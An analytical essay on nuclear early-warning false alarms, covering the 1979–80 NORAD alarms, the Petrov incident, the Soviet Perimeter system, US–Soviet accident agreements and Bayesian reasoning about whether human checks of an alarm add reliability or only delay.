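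Carter's decision during the exercise is still secret. The Archive thinks he probably ordered retaliation but cannot say whether he did before or after the imaginary warheads landed. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the other participants to destroy any tapes or transcripts.

The published papers suggest that Carter was rehearsing a response to an attack that the scenario treated as real, rather than practising how to question an alarm. Some later scenarios came closer to testing whether a President would question one. One combined an attack from submarines with a "loss of sensors", and in another, saboteurs cut the ground links carrying data from the infrared satellites. A President in either exercise would have had to decide what the missing data meant, but the documents do not show that Carter took part.

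### What political context can add

An official on a conference call has no sensors of his own, so he can ask the officers to check something again but has to rely on them for the answer. He may know better than they do whether an attack is likely at that moment. For example, he may have read the latest intelligence or spoken to the Soviet ambassador the day before.

Probability theory separates the two contributions:

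odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)

How much an alarm should raise the odds of an attack depends on the sensors and on the officers who know how often they fail. The official's knowledge mainly affects the odds before the alarm. Suppose an alarm is a thousand times likelier during an attack than at other times. If the odds of an attack were one to a million beforehand, they are now one to a thousand, and the alarm is almost certainly false. If a severe crisis had already raised the odds to one to a thousand, they are now even. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two sensible officials could read the same alarm differently.

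Political context is therefore least reassuring when an error would do the most harm. Sagan argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if relations with Moscow had been worse or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Officials might then have launched bombers, or done something worse. An official who relied too heavily on calm relations could also dismiss a real warning, because an enemy who wanted surprise would try to attack when an attack seemed unlikely.

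Officials can also refuse to be rushed. NORAD's commander had to give an assessment within minutes, but the President does not have to respond with an order, and an adviser can remind him of that. Brown was relying on people at every level when he assured Carter in June 1980 that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". That assurance was too strong, because nobody had tested those safeguards with a false alarm during a crisis as severe as that of 1962.

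### Asking the other side

The President can also ask the supposed attacker. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit and decode. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, the *hotline*, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, although it is popularly imagined as a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated.

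On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one to modernise the hotline with satellite circuits and one to reduce the risk of an accident causing nuclear war. The second requires each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could start a war. The government whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also report unidentified objects that its warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems, if these create a risk of war. In other unexplained incidents, either may ask the other for information.

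Writing and translating such a message from scratch would take time. In September 1976 the two sides signed a further protocol on *NUCFLASH* messages, which they could prepare in advance. In American military reporting, the term refers to an incident, such as an accidental launch or detonation, that could lead to nuclear war. The protocol took effect in March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until the Carter library released it in 2013.

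An answer is less useful if an attacker would give the same one. The President would have learned very little from a Soviet denial, because Moscow would have denied an attack whether or not there was one. An admission would have been more useful because American officers could have checked it. If the Soviet leader had said that one missile had left a particular base by accident, they could have compared the place and number with their own data. If they had found more missiles, they would have known that he was lying or did not know what his forces were doing. He could also have made a false admission to delay retaliation, so it is safest to rely on an answer when waiting would do little harm anyway.

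Exchanging messages would therefore work much better for an accident like the one at Goldsboro, or a single stray missile, than for an apparent attack by hundreds of missiles. The four or five minutes in Odom's case would hardly have been enough to get a question to Moscow, let alone receive an answer.

Advance notice avoids this problem. The 1971 agreement requires it only for planned missile launches that go beyond a country's own territory toward the other country, so it probably did not cover the Soviet training shots of March 1980, which landed in Kamchatka. A 1988 agreement closed most of this gap by requiring at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice also has to reach the radar crews, and it did not reach them before the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch that alarmed Boris Yeltsin's government.

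The 1971 agreement did not clearly cover a false alarm from a country's own computer either, although such an alarm can frighten the other side if it sees aircraft taking off in response. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm through his ambassador five days later, once American newspapers had reported it. He called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the top American leaders about it.

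American officials called parts of the Soviet complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable", though they could reasonably have answered that the officers had dismissed the alarm before those leaders had anything to decide. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting and objected to what he saw as complacency about false alarms. Moscow later said the reply was not satisfactory. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. A defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

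## Soviet and Russian ways of confirming an attack

Training data caused a false alarm in the Soviet warning system nearly two years before the same thing happened at NORAD. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting senior party official how it worked. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, which would have transmitted any launch order. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

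Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that nobody began the procedure for retaliation. He warns that there are almost no documents on such events. Most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and this is also true of the best-known Soviet false alarm.

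### The night of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites monitored the American missile fields from orbits that took them nearly a tenth of the way to the moon. They viewed the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down, so that a missile five or ten miles up would stand out against black space. Forden writes that this angle should also have reduced false alarms, because light from clouds or snow had to cross more of the atmosphere to reach the sensors. A computer on the ground determined whether the satellites had detected a launch, and operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

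The Soviet Union put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The duty officer that night, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was a software engineer who mostly refined the system's programs but also regularly worked 12-hour shifts at its command centre, Serpukhov-15.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said a second launch appeared a minute later, then three more, and the display changed to "missile strike".

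Sources disagree about what Petrov had to do next. He told the BBC that the decision was his and that the protocol required him to base it on the computer's readings. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article that relies largely on the retired Russian general Vasily Lata, says that assessing the alarm was not his job and that he had to report it to the main warning centre, where officers would check it against other sensors. In both accounts, he had to report any attack to someone more senior.

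Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the system had malfunctioned. By one of his accounts, this was two minutes after the alarm. Forden and the BBC both write that he refused to pass the alert on. This is misleading, because the computer had probably already sent it up the chain automatically, and Petrov added his opinion that it was false. armscontrol.ru notes that, in Petrov's later account, the General Staff seems to have been calling him for more information.

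Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alert was that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". Soviet officers expected an American attack to be massive. This reason was weaker than it sounds, because Soviet planners also feared an attack on the country's leadership, which might have needed only a few missiles. But missiles from American silos would have taken about half an hour to arrive, making them a slow way to carry out such an attack.

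Petrov also distrusted the new system, and the strength of the alert made him more suspicious. The signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. If those checks used data from the same satellite, one misleading signal could have passed them all. In Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he simply describes "a funny feeling in my gut".

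The best immediate evidence came from the operators watching the satellite picture, who saw no missiles. The picture came from the same sensors as the alarm, so it could reveal a computer error but not every satellite fault. The PIR Center notes that Petrov sometimes said these operators had helped him decide and sometimes said the rules forbade him to use their reports.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also mentions that the ground radars had detected nothing. This was very weak evidence when Petrov made his decision. Even the American BMEWS radars detected missiles well after satellites did, and Soviet radars would have taken longer to detect missiles from American silos because none were so far forward. Petrov told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure and put the odds at 50-50. He felt relief only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

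According to Podvig, a high-level commission later reported to the minister of defence that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. It was afternoon over the American missile fields, and the sun, the satellite and the fields had lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden says this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. The Soviet Union later launched warning satellites into a different kind of orbit, apparently to view the same fields from a second angle. A reflection that dazzled one satellite would then be unlikely to dazzle the other.

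### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov had no means of launching a missile, though popular accounts credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war. His command centre reported to the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Petrov once said his post had a red button that nobody had wired up, but Lata says there was no button.

The argument for Petrov's importance is that a different officer might have endorsed the alarm. Petrov thought so, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education. He told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, none of his superiors would have objected. The alarm also came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, according to RFE/RL.

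But the officers above him had good reasons to doubt an alarm even if he had endorsed it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew the equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Rocket Forces command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and did not obey. In 1983 the higher command centres could also have checked the radars, which would have given more information as the minutes passed.

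Lata goes further and says that Oko was still in trial operation and not yet part of the system for deciding on retaliation. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's statement that the Soviet Union had formally accepted Oko nine months earlier, though an army may do so before relying on a system.

Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. That lack of evidence counts for little because few records are public. His description of the command chain is a stronger argument, because several people would have had to make the same mistake for the alarm to lead to a launch. Petrov's report probably made the alarm easier to dismiss, but it was not the only obstacle.

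### Waiting for an explosion

Podvig also thinks the usual story exaggerates the danger because Soviet leaders did not plan to launch missiles on a warning alone. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission recommended that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles that survived. The leadership considered launching on warning but rejected the idea.

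Soviet planners distinguished three ways to respond to an attack:

| Response | Russian term | When the leaders order the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* | before any warhead explodes |
| Launch during the attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | after the first explosions, with more warheads still on the way |
| Riding out the attack | *otvetnyy udar* | after the attack |

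In English, Podvig calls the second response "launch from under attack". This is easy to confuse with the American term "launch under attack", which belongs in the first row. A leader choosing the second response would already have reports of detonations.

The Soviet Union could afford to wait in the 1970s because American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of its silos. It also had less time than the United States to check a warning. If leaders want both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, the slower sensor determines how long they have:

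time to decide = flight time − time until the slower sensor reports − time to carry out the order

In an example with invented numbers, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, satellites report it after 2 minutes, radars report it after 18, and carrying out a launch order takes 8. Leaders who trust the satellites alone have 20 minutes to decide, but those who wait for the radars have only 4. Adding satellites therefore did not solve the Soviet problem, because leaders who wanted radar confirmation still had little time to decide.

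The Soviet procedure split the launch decision in two. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff received a credible alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a *preliminary command* through portable terminals called Cheget. The command connected the communication links for a launch order but did not launch anything.

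The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After that, the leaders could order a launch or decide against it. Podvig, drawing on an interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes, says the leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident. If this account is right, the worst likely result of endorsing the 1983 alarm was a preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed the preparations and mistaken them for the start of an attack.

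The system also had a safeguard against a leader who wanted to strike first. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains that nobody could issue a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning system. For a first strike, the supreme commander and the minister of defence would both have had to order officers to generate that signal by hand.

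In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch its missiles during an attack. It hardened the missiles and other equipment so that a missile could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Soviet leaders would still wait for the first explosions before launching, but they would no longer wait for the attack to end.

Other writers disagree with Podvig. The Federation of American Scientists page *Strategic Command and Control* says the Soviet Union built its command system around launch on warning. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly said it would wait until after an attack. Podvig's 2001 book listed launch on warning among the main Soviet options, but he has since concluded that the book borrowed American terms that did not fit.

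He acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, so the dispute is mainly about what the leaders intended. The preliminary command doesn't settle this, because they would have needed it whether they launched on warning or after an attack. Better evidence comes from people who worked on the system and from a Soviet document on mobile missiles. The document says the military expected only about 15 percent of the launchers to survive an attack and thought these could still destroy 80 targets. The planners were clearly preparing to retaliate after heavy losses. This doesn't prove that a frightened leader would have waited. Moscow never explained the procedure to Washington.

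### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions has an obvious drawback, because the first ones might kill the leaders who are supposed to order retaliation. Perimeter was the Soviet backup for this situation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed important details. His account and the 2001 chapter together suggest this sequence:

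1. The leaders authorise a reserve command centre to retaliate if they are lost, probably when they issue the preliminary command. The General Staff activates the system by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio bunker. Blair places this bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow.
2. Detectors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using seismic signals and other effects.
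3. Other equipment checks whether the centre has lost contact with the leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, the small crew in the bunker can send the launch order.
5. A buried antenna transmits the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These take off and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. Missiles in silos receive the broadcast and can launch without any action by their local crews.

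On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair says this was a test of the system. The General Staff activated it from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and a radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay could work, but the flights alone could not show who would make the decision in a war.

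Blair calls Perimeter a "doomsday machine" and says everything was automatic except some mechanical procedures that a small team carried out. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic and describes a few people in a deep bunker who could launch the command rockets. The disagreement is partly about what "automatic" means. Podvig accepts that missiles could launch without local crews, but he denies that a machine would decide whether to retaliate.

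The designers did consider an automatic launch. Under the original plan in the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The leaders could have cancelled retaliation after a false alarm, but a broken communications link could have blocked their order and led to a launch, just as their deaths could. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed this version, partly because officials feared they might not be able to stop it.

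The strongest evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter is a Soviet document from 1985. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a complaint by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's military industry department, that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis after notifying the adversary. Belyakov wrote this after the test of November 1984, and he would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter had already worked that way.

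An interview with Kataev, a former Soviet official, suggests instead that the launch was automatic. According to a blog summary of the interview by Rijmenants (2010), once the leaders had removed a block, sensors would trigger a command rocket if they registered a flash, seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density. Kataev may have been describing the rejected plan, or the summary may have left out the crew. Belyakov's complaint is better evidence for 1985 because he wrote it at the time, though it cannot show what Soviet engineers built later.

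Podvig concludes from the documents that Perimeter never operated in a fully automatic mode. But the details of its bunker, crew and sensors come mostly from interviews, and he says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew had to refuse or delay. The National Security Archive thinks only declassification by Russia can establish how the system developed.

The crew would also have had little means of checking whether there had been an attack. They would have known that there had been explosions and that Moscow was silent. As at Ellsberg's airfields, one accident, in this case near the main command post, could have caused both. Reports of explosions across the country would have been much better evidence of an attack. Requiring prior activation protected against an accident in peacetime, but the leaders would have activated the system in a crisis, when people were most likely to mistake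 an accident for an attack.

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

At about 06:24 GMT on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from that site. It flew towards the North Pole, climbed to about 1,500 km and passed through the view of a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators.

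Forden writes that the rocket's path resembled that of a submarine-launched American Trident missile sent to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He thinks that for a few moments Russia was ready to launch a full-scale attack. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to his military leaders.

Podvig accepts that the radar detected the rocket and that the system probably generated an alarm, but he doubts the rest. None of the knowledgeable sources without a stake in the story confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated a Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch, which could explain his remark. The first news report, from the Interfax agency, cited a defence ministry source and said Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no such defences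 in the region. Interfax withdrew the report about an hour later.

Even Forden thinks Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields continuously. This was useful evidence because a high-altitude explosion would have made most sense as the first step in a larger attack. But satellites watching those fields could not rule out more missiles from submarines. Russia would have had to rely on its radars to detect those, and the supposed Trident would soon have blinded them.

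Podvig's doubts about the terminals seem justified, but the question matters less if he is right about the procedure. In that case, the conference call could have produced at most a preliminary command, and no account claims that it did. Nothing exploded, so the leaders would not have received the confirmation they were supposed to wait for.

### What Russian doctrine counts as reliable data

Recent Russian doctrine explicitly allows a response before any warhead explodes. In the 2020 version, which Podvig quotes, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 the government added, as further grounds for nuclear use, reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". This covers weapons such as aircraft, cruise missiles and drones once they cross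 the Russian border.

These clauses do not specify how many kinds of sensor must agree, or who decides whether the data are reliable. Under the older procedure, officers at several command centres would assess the alarm before the leaders discussed it. The Carnegie Endowment warns that cyberattacks have increased the potential for false alerts, so a leader would need some assurance that the data were genuine as well as technically consistent.

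Podvig expects Russia's basic procedure to resemble the Soviet one despite the new wording. He thinks the wording could be meant to make an attacker less certain of the response, and he points out that geography still leaves Russian leaders little time to decide on a warning alone. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) saw "absolutely no reason" to believe that Russia or the United States had given up launch on warning. Both could be right, since a government can keep the option of launching on warning and still prefer to wait for an explosion.

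## Does a human check add reliability or only delay?

Soviet planners seem to have accepted heavy losses in return for near certainty that an attack was real. American planners often worried more about the minutes lost to verification. In a 1968 history quoted by the National Security Archive, the Strategic Air Command suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarines, whose missiles might stop American missiles from leaving their silos.

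The case against a human check is strongest for missile alarms. By the time an officer looks at a display, computers have compared the signals with those of earlier launches. He has no sensor of his own and may take several minutes to reach the same answer. If the attack is real, the country could lose its command posts and many of its missiles because of the delay. He may also dismiss a real attack.

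A human check can add reliability because a computer can consider only the explanations its designers thought of, whereas an officer can telephone a radar station or notice that an attack makes no sense. Better sensors don't remove the need for such checks. In a 2011 instruction, U.S. Strategic Command acknowledged that its staff could adjust the rate of false reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated" (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*).

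A human check can add reliability or only delay, because some checks are much better than others. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much it changes the estimated probability that an attack is real and on how much harm the delay could cause.

### What a check does to the odds

The formula that combines an alarm with its political context is called *Bayes' rule*, and it also works for a series of checks:

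odds after the checks = odds before × *R*₁ × *R*₂ × …

Each *R* is the likelihood ratio of one check. If a check "passes" an alarm when it judges the alarm to be real, then

*R* = P(pass | attack) / P(pass | no attack)

The ratios can be multiplied in this way only if the checks make their mistakes independently.

Warning officers evaluated 147 possible threats to North America in eighteen months, or 98 a year. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, and that an attack would produce one such alarm. There would then be 98,000 false alarms for every real one. Suppose also that each check passes 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, so the ratio of the two, *R*, is 95. Only the count of 147 comes from the record, and the other inputs are assumptions.

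| Checks the alarm has passed | Odds that it is real | False alarms that get this far | Real attacks rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 98,000 | 98 a year | none |
| One | about 1 to 1,000 | about one a year | 5% |
| Two, with independent errors | about 9 to 100 | about one a century | nearly 10% |
| Two, when the second passes half the false alarms that the first passed | about 1 to 540 | about one every two years | nearly 10% |

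Two independent checks would therefore remove almost every false alarm, but an alarm that passed both would still be about eleven times more likely to be false than real, because real attacks are so rare in this example.

The checks would also reject nearly 10% of real attacks, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. With one attack expected every 1,000 years, they would reject a real attack about once every 10,000 years.

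The 1% figure roughly matches experience. Four threat assessment conferences took place in those eighteen months. If they all came from the 147 possible threats, officers let nearly 3% through, and in one of the four cases they already agreed that the alarm was false. The 95% figure is a guess, because no real attack has tested the officers, and people who check machines also make mistakes.

The starting odds also depend on which alarms are counted. Most of the 147 involved a few objects at most, while a Soviet first strike would probably have been large. False reports of a large or growing attack appeared on the screens on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, or about twice a year over the period. If only those are counted, the starting odds of a real attack are 1 to 2,000. One check raises them to about 1 to 21, and two independent checks make a real attack more than four times as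 likely as a false alarm. An officer would then have good reason to believe the warning, provided the checks were in fact independent.

### Checks that share an error

In the last row of the table, the second check has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, instead of 95. It still recognises 95% of real attacks, but whatever misled the first check also misleads the second half the time.

Engineers have often overestimated how independent warning sources and communication lines are. In 1961, lines assumed to be separate all ran through one relay station in Colorado. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack seemed to come from both satellites and radars.

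By the same test, a general who rereads the screen that raised the alarm has a ratio close to 1 and adds only delay, however experienced he is. A junior officer who telephones a radar site can add a great deal of reliability, because the site's staff can see data that never passed through the faulty computer.

Some errors are common to all the sensors. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the nuclear researchers Montoya and Kemp point out that neither satellites nor radars can show whether a missile carries an armed warhead. They also describe how, on 10 January 1984, a faulty guidance computer signaled to operators that a Minuteman missile was starting its own launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there was any real risk.

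If a Russian missile launched itself, American satellites and radars would both detect it correctly. Their agreement would rule out a sensor fault but would be almost no evidence of whether the launch was an accident or an attack. The number of missiles or a message from Moscow would be better evidence.

### Estimates built on very few events

Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck model how commanders should interpret signals from radars and satellites. They treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as signals arrive. Because there are so few data, they also ask how to handle uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and whether that uncertainty should affect a decision with such high stakes.

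An invented example shows how it can. Suppose officers do not know whether a type of check passes 0.1% or 1.9% of false alarms, and consider the two equally likely. The average is 1%, which is all they need for a single check. But if they use two checks of this type, the chance that a false alarm passes both is

(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.00018

This is nearly twice the 0.0001 they would get by squaring the average. If the equipment is worse than they think, it is worse in both checks, so their ignorance has much the same effect as a shared error.

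In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, from launching on warning to launching only on impact. For each, they calculated the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond, either because the warning system failed or because the attack had destroyed part of the force. They called their treatment of how many weapons would survive "very crude". In a later paper, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell modeled an analyst who must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting for more signals, some of which may be correlated. They applied the model to Pearl Harbor.

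In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause a disaster. In the simplest branch, a false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the leaders, and the leaders decide to launch. For the number of alarms, they used American counts from 1977 to 1983, which ranged from 43 to 255 a year.

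They also modelled the time available for checking. If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and leaders must decide within *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

P(unresolved) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

A few extra minutes can make a large difference if officers keep finding new evidence at the same rate. If they take two minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, about 14% of false alarms remain unresolved after four minutes, but only about 0.25% after twelve.

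Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. If both countries instead kept their submarines far enough from each other's coasts that submarine missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones, the main estimate fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. This is limited evidence that time to check is valuable, because the model assumes that more time resolves more alarms.

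The lack of data also strongly affects the estimate. When a step had never failed in *n* trials, Barrett and colleagues used a Bayesian formula that gives an average failure probability of 1/(*n* + 2). Four threat assessment conferences without a missile attack conference would give a probability of one in six. That figure reflects the small number of trials and doesn't mean that one conference in six nearly led to disaster.

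The absence of a nuclear war does not settle the matter either. It is evidence against the highest estimates of the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, but it fits most of the others. If the chance were 2%, the probability of forty years without a mistaken launch would be about 45%. At 7%, it would be about 5%.

### The price of a few minutes

Suppose a leader will launch unless a further check shows that the alarm is false. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *s* the share of false alarms that the check catches, *M* the harm of a mistaken launch, and *L* the harm of responding late, or not at all, to a real attack.

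The alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, and the check then prevents a mistaken launch in a share *s* of cases. If the attack is real, checking costs *L*. So checking pays when

(1 − *p*)*sM* > *pL*

This assumes that every check of a real attack causes the full loss *L*, which favors acting quickly, because a short delay may cause no loss.

At the odds of 1 to 1,000 in the table, a second check that catches only half the false alarms is worthwhile unless *L* is more than about 500 times *M*. At even odds, the same check is worthwhile only if *M* is more than twice *L*. The argument for haste is therefore weak for an ordinary peacetime alarm and much stronger in a crisis, or after several independent checks have failed to explain the alarm.

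*L* seems unlikely to be hundreds of times *M*, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while in a real attack the war has already started and launching before the warheads land would not stop them. But *L* can still be large if the leader would lose the ability to respond.

Military planners already make this comparison. According to Hayes, commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports to get warnings faster, a policy known as "assured" warning, because their forces have very little time to react and taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. For warning of an attack on North America, Strategic Command requires unambiguous reports, because an error could contribute to a nuclear launch.

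In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how to lower *L*. He wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." If a country loses nothing by responding an hour later, its leaders can wait for better evidence. If its weapons will be gone in fifteen minutes, they have to choose between starting a war over a false alarm and losing their means of retaliation. Schelling therefore saw a choice between spending on better warning and spending on forces that could survive without it, such as submarines and missiles in strong silos.

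He saw a second benefit in survivable forces. If Soviet leaders knew that the United States could safely wait, they would be less afraid of a hasty American attack and so less tempted to attack first. He therefore distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but it would make leaders less desperate to act on an ambiguous warning.

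Vulnerable silos have the opposite effect. In the 1970s many American officials feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman force. The Pentagon planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters so that the Soviet Union could not find them, but Nevada and Utah rejected the plan. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that the Pentagon then put 50 MX missiles in existing silos and adopted launch under attack as a cheap "interim" solution. Papers kept by the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev later showed that Soviet missiles still lacked the necessary accuracy in 1991, so American planners had overestimated what they would lose by waiting.

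Submarines now make the loss even smaller. The United States has about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles, and an attacker would struggle to find the submarines at sea. Montoya and Kemp also simulated Russian attacks on all 400 American missile silos, running each attack 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disrupted another incoming warhead. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile.

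They argue that 102 surviving missiles would be enough. Under their assumptions, the United States would need 300 of its 400 missiles to attack Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, Russia's silos would be empty, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover those other targets. This comparison is slightly too favourable, because the 300 include about 20 for bomber and submarine bases that might still matter. But the resulting shortfall is small, and the calculation leaves out the submarines.

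The more serious difficulty is whether anyone could order those weapons fired. Blair (2020) argues in *Loose cannons* that during the Cold War, a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communications could have paralysed the American response. SAC's airborne command post, Looking Glass, had the best chance of surviving. But its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam, and analysts predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would disable its controls within minutes.

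The military has since protected command aircraft against the pulse, but Blair thought other weaknesses had worsened. He expected the submarines to last for weeks or months but the command network to last for only minutes or hours. If he was right, an estimate of *L* based on counting surviving missiles is too low. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan reduced the problem by letting senior officers launch weapons in some circumstances if they lost contact with Washington. That made waiting less risky but increased the number of people who could start or widen a nuclear war. Blair says President Clinton withdrew this authority in about 1993.

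### The dispute over launching on warning

Blair, who practised launching on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, became the policy's best-known critic. His reconstruction of the present procedure shows that it leaves little time to check the warning in an attack by land-based Russian missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
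| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the President |
| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The President chooses, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews authenticate the order |

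The President hears the briefing before radars can confirm the satellite warning. Dual phenomenology, which requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, can still stop a launch, but the radar evidence arrives while he is already considering his options. Submarine-launched missiles have about half the flight time of land-based ones.

Blair also claimed, in a passage von Hippel quotes, that crews lost their jobs after the two most frightening false alarms because they took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three. If his account is correct, the military punished people for taking longer over a check that reached the right answer. Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, praised the officers who dismissed the alarm of June 1980.

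Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack) when confirming a warning. Any two of the three could justify high confidence. During a crisis, intelligence might already have pointed to an attack, so one false satellite signal might have been enough for high confidence.

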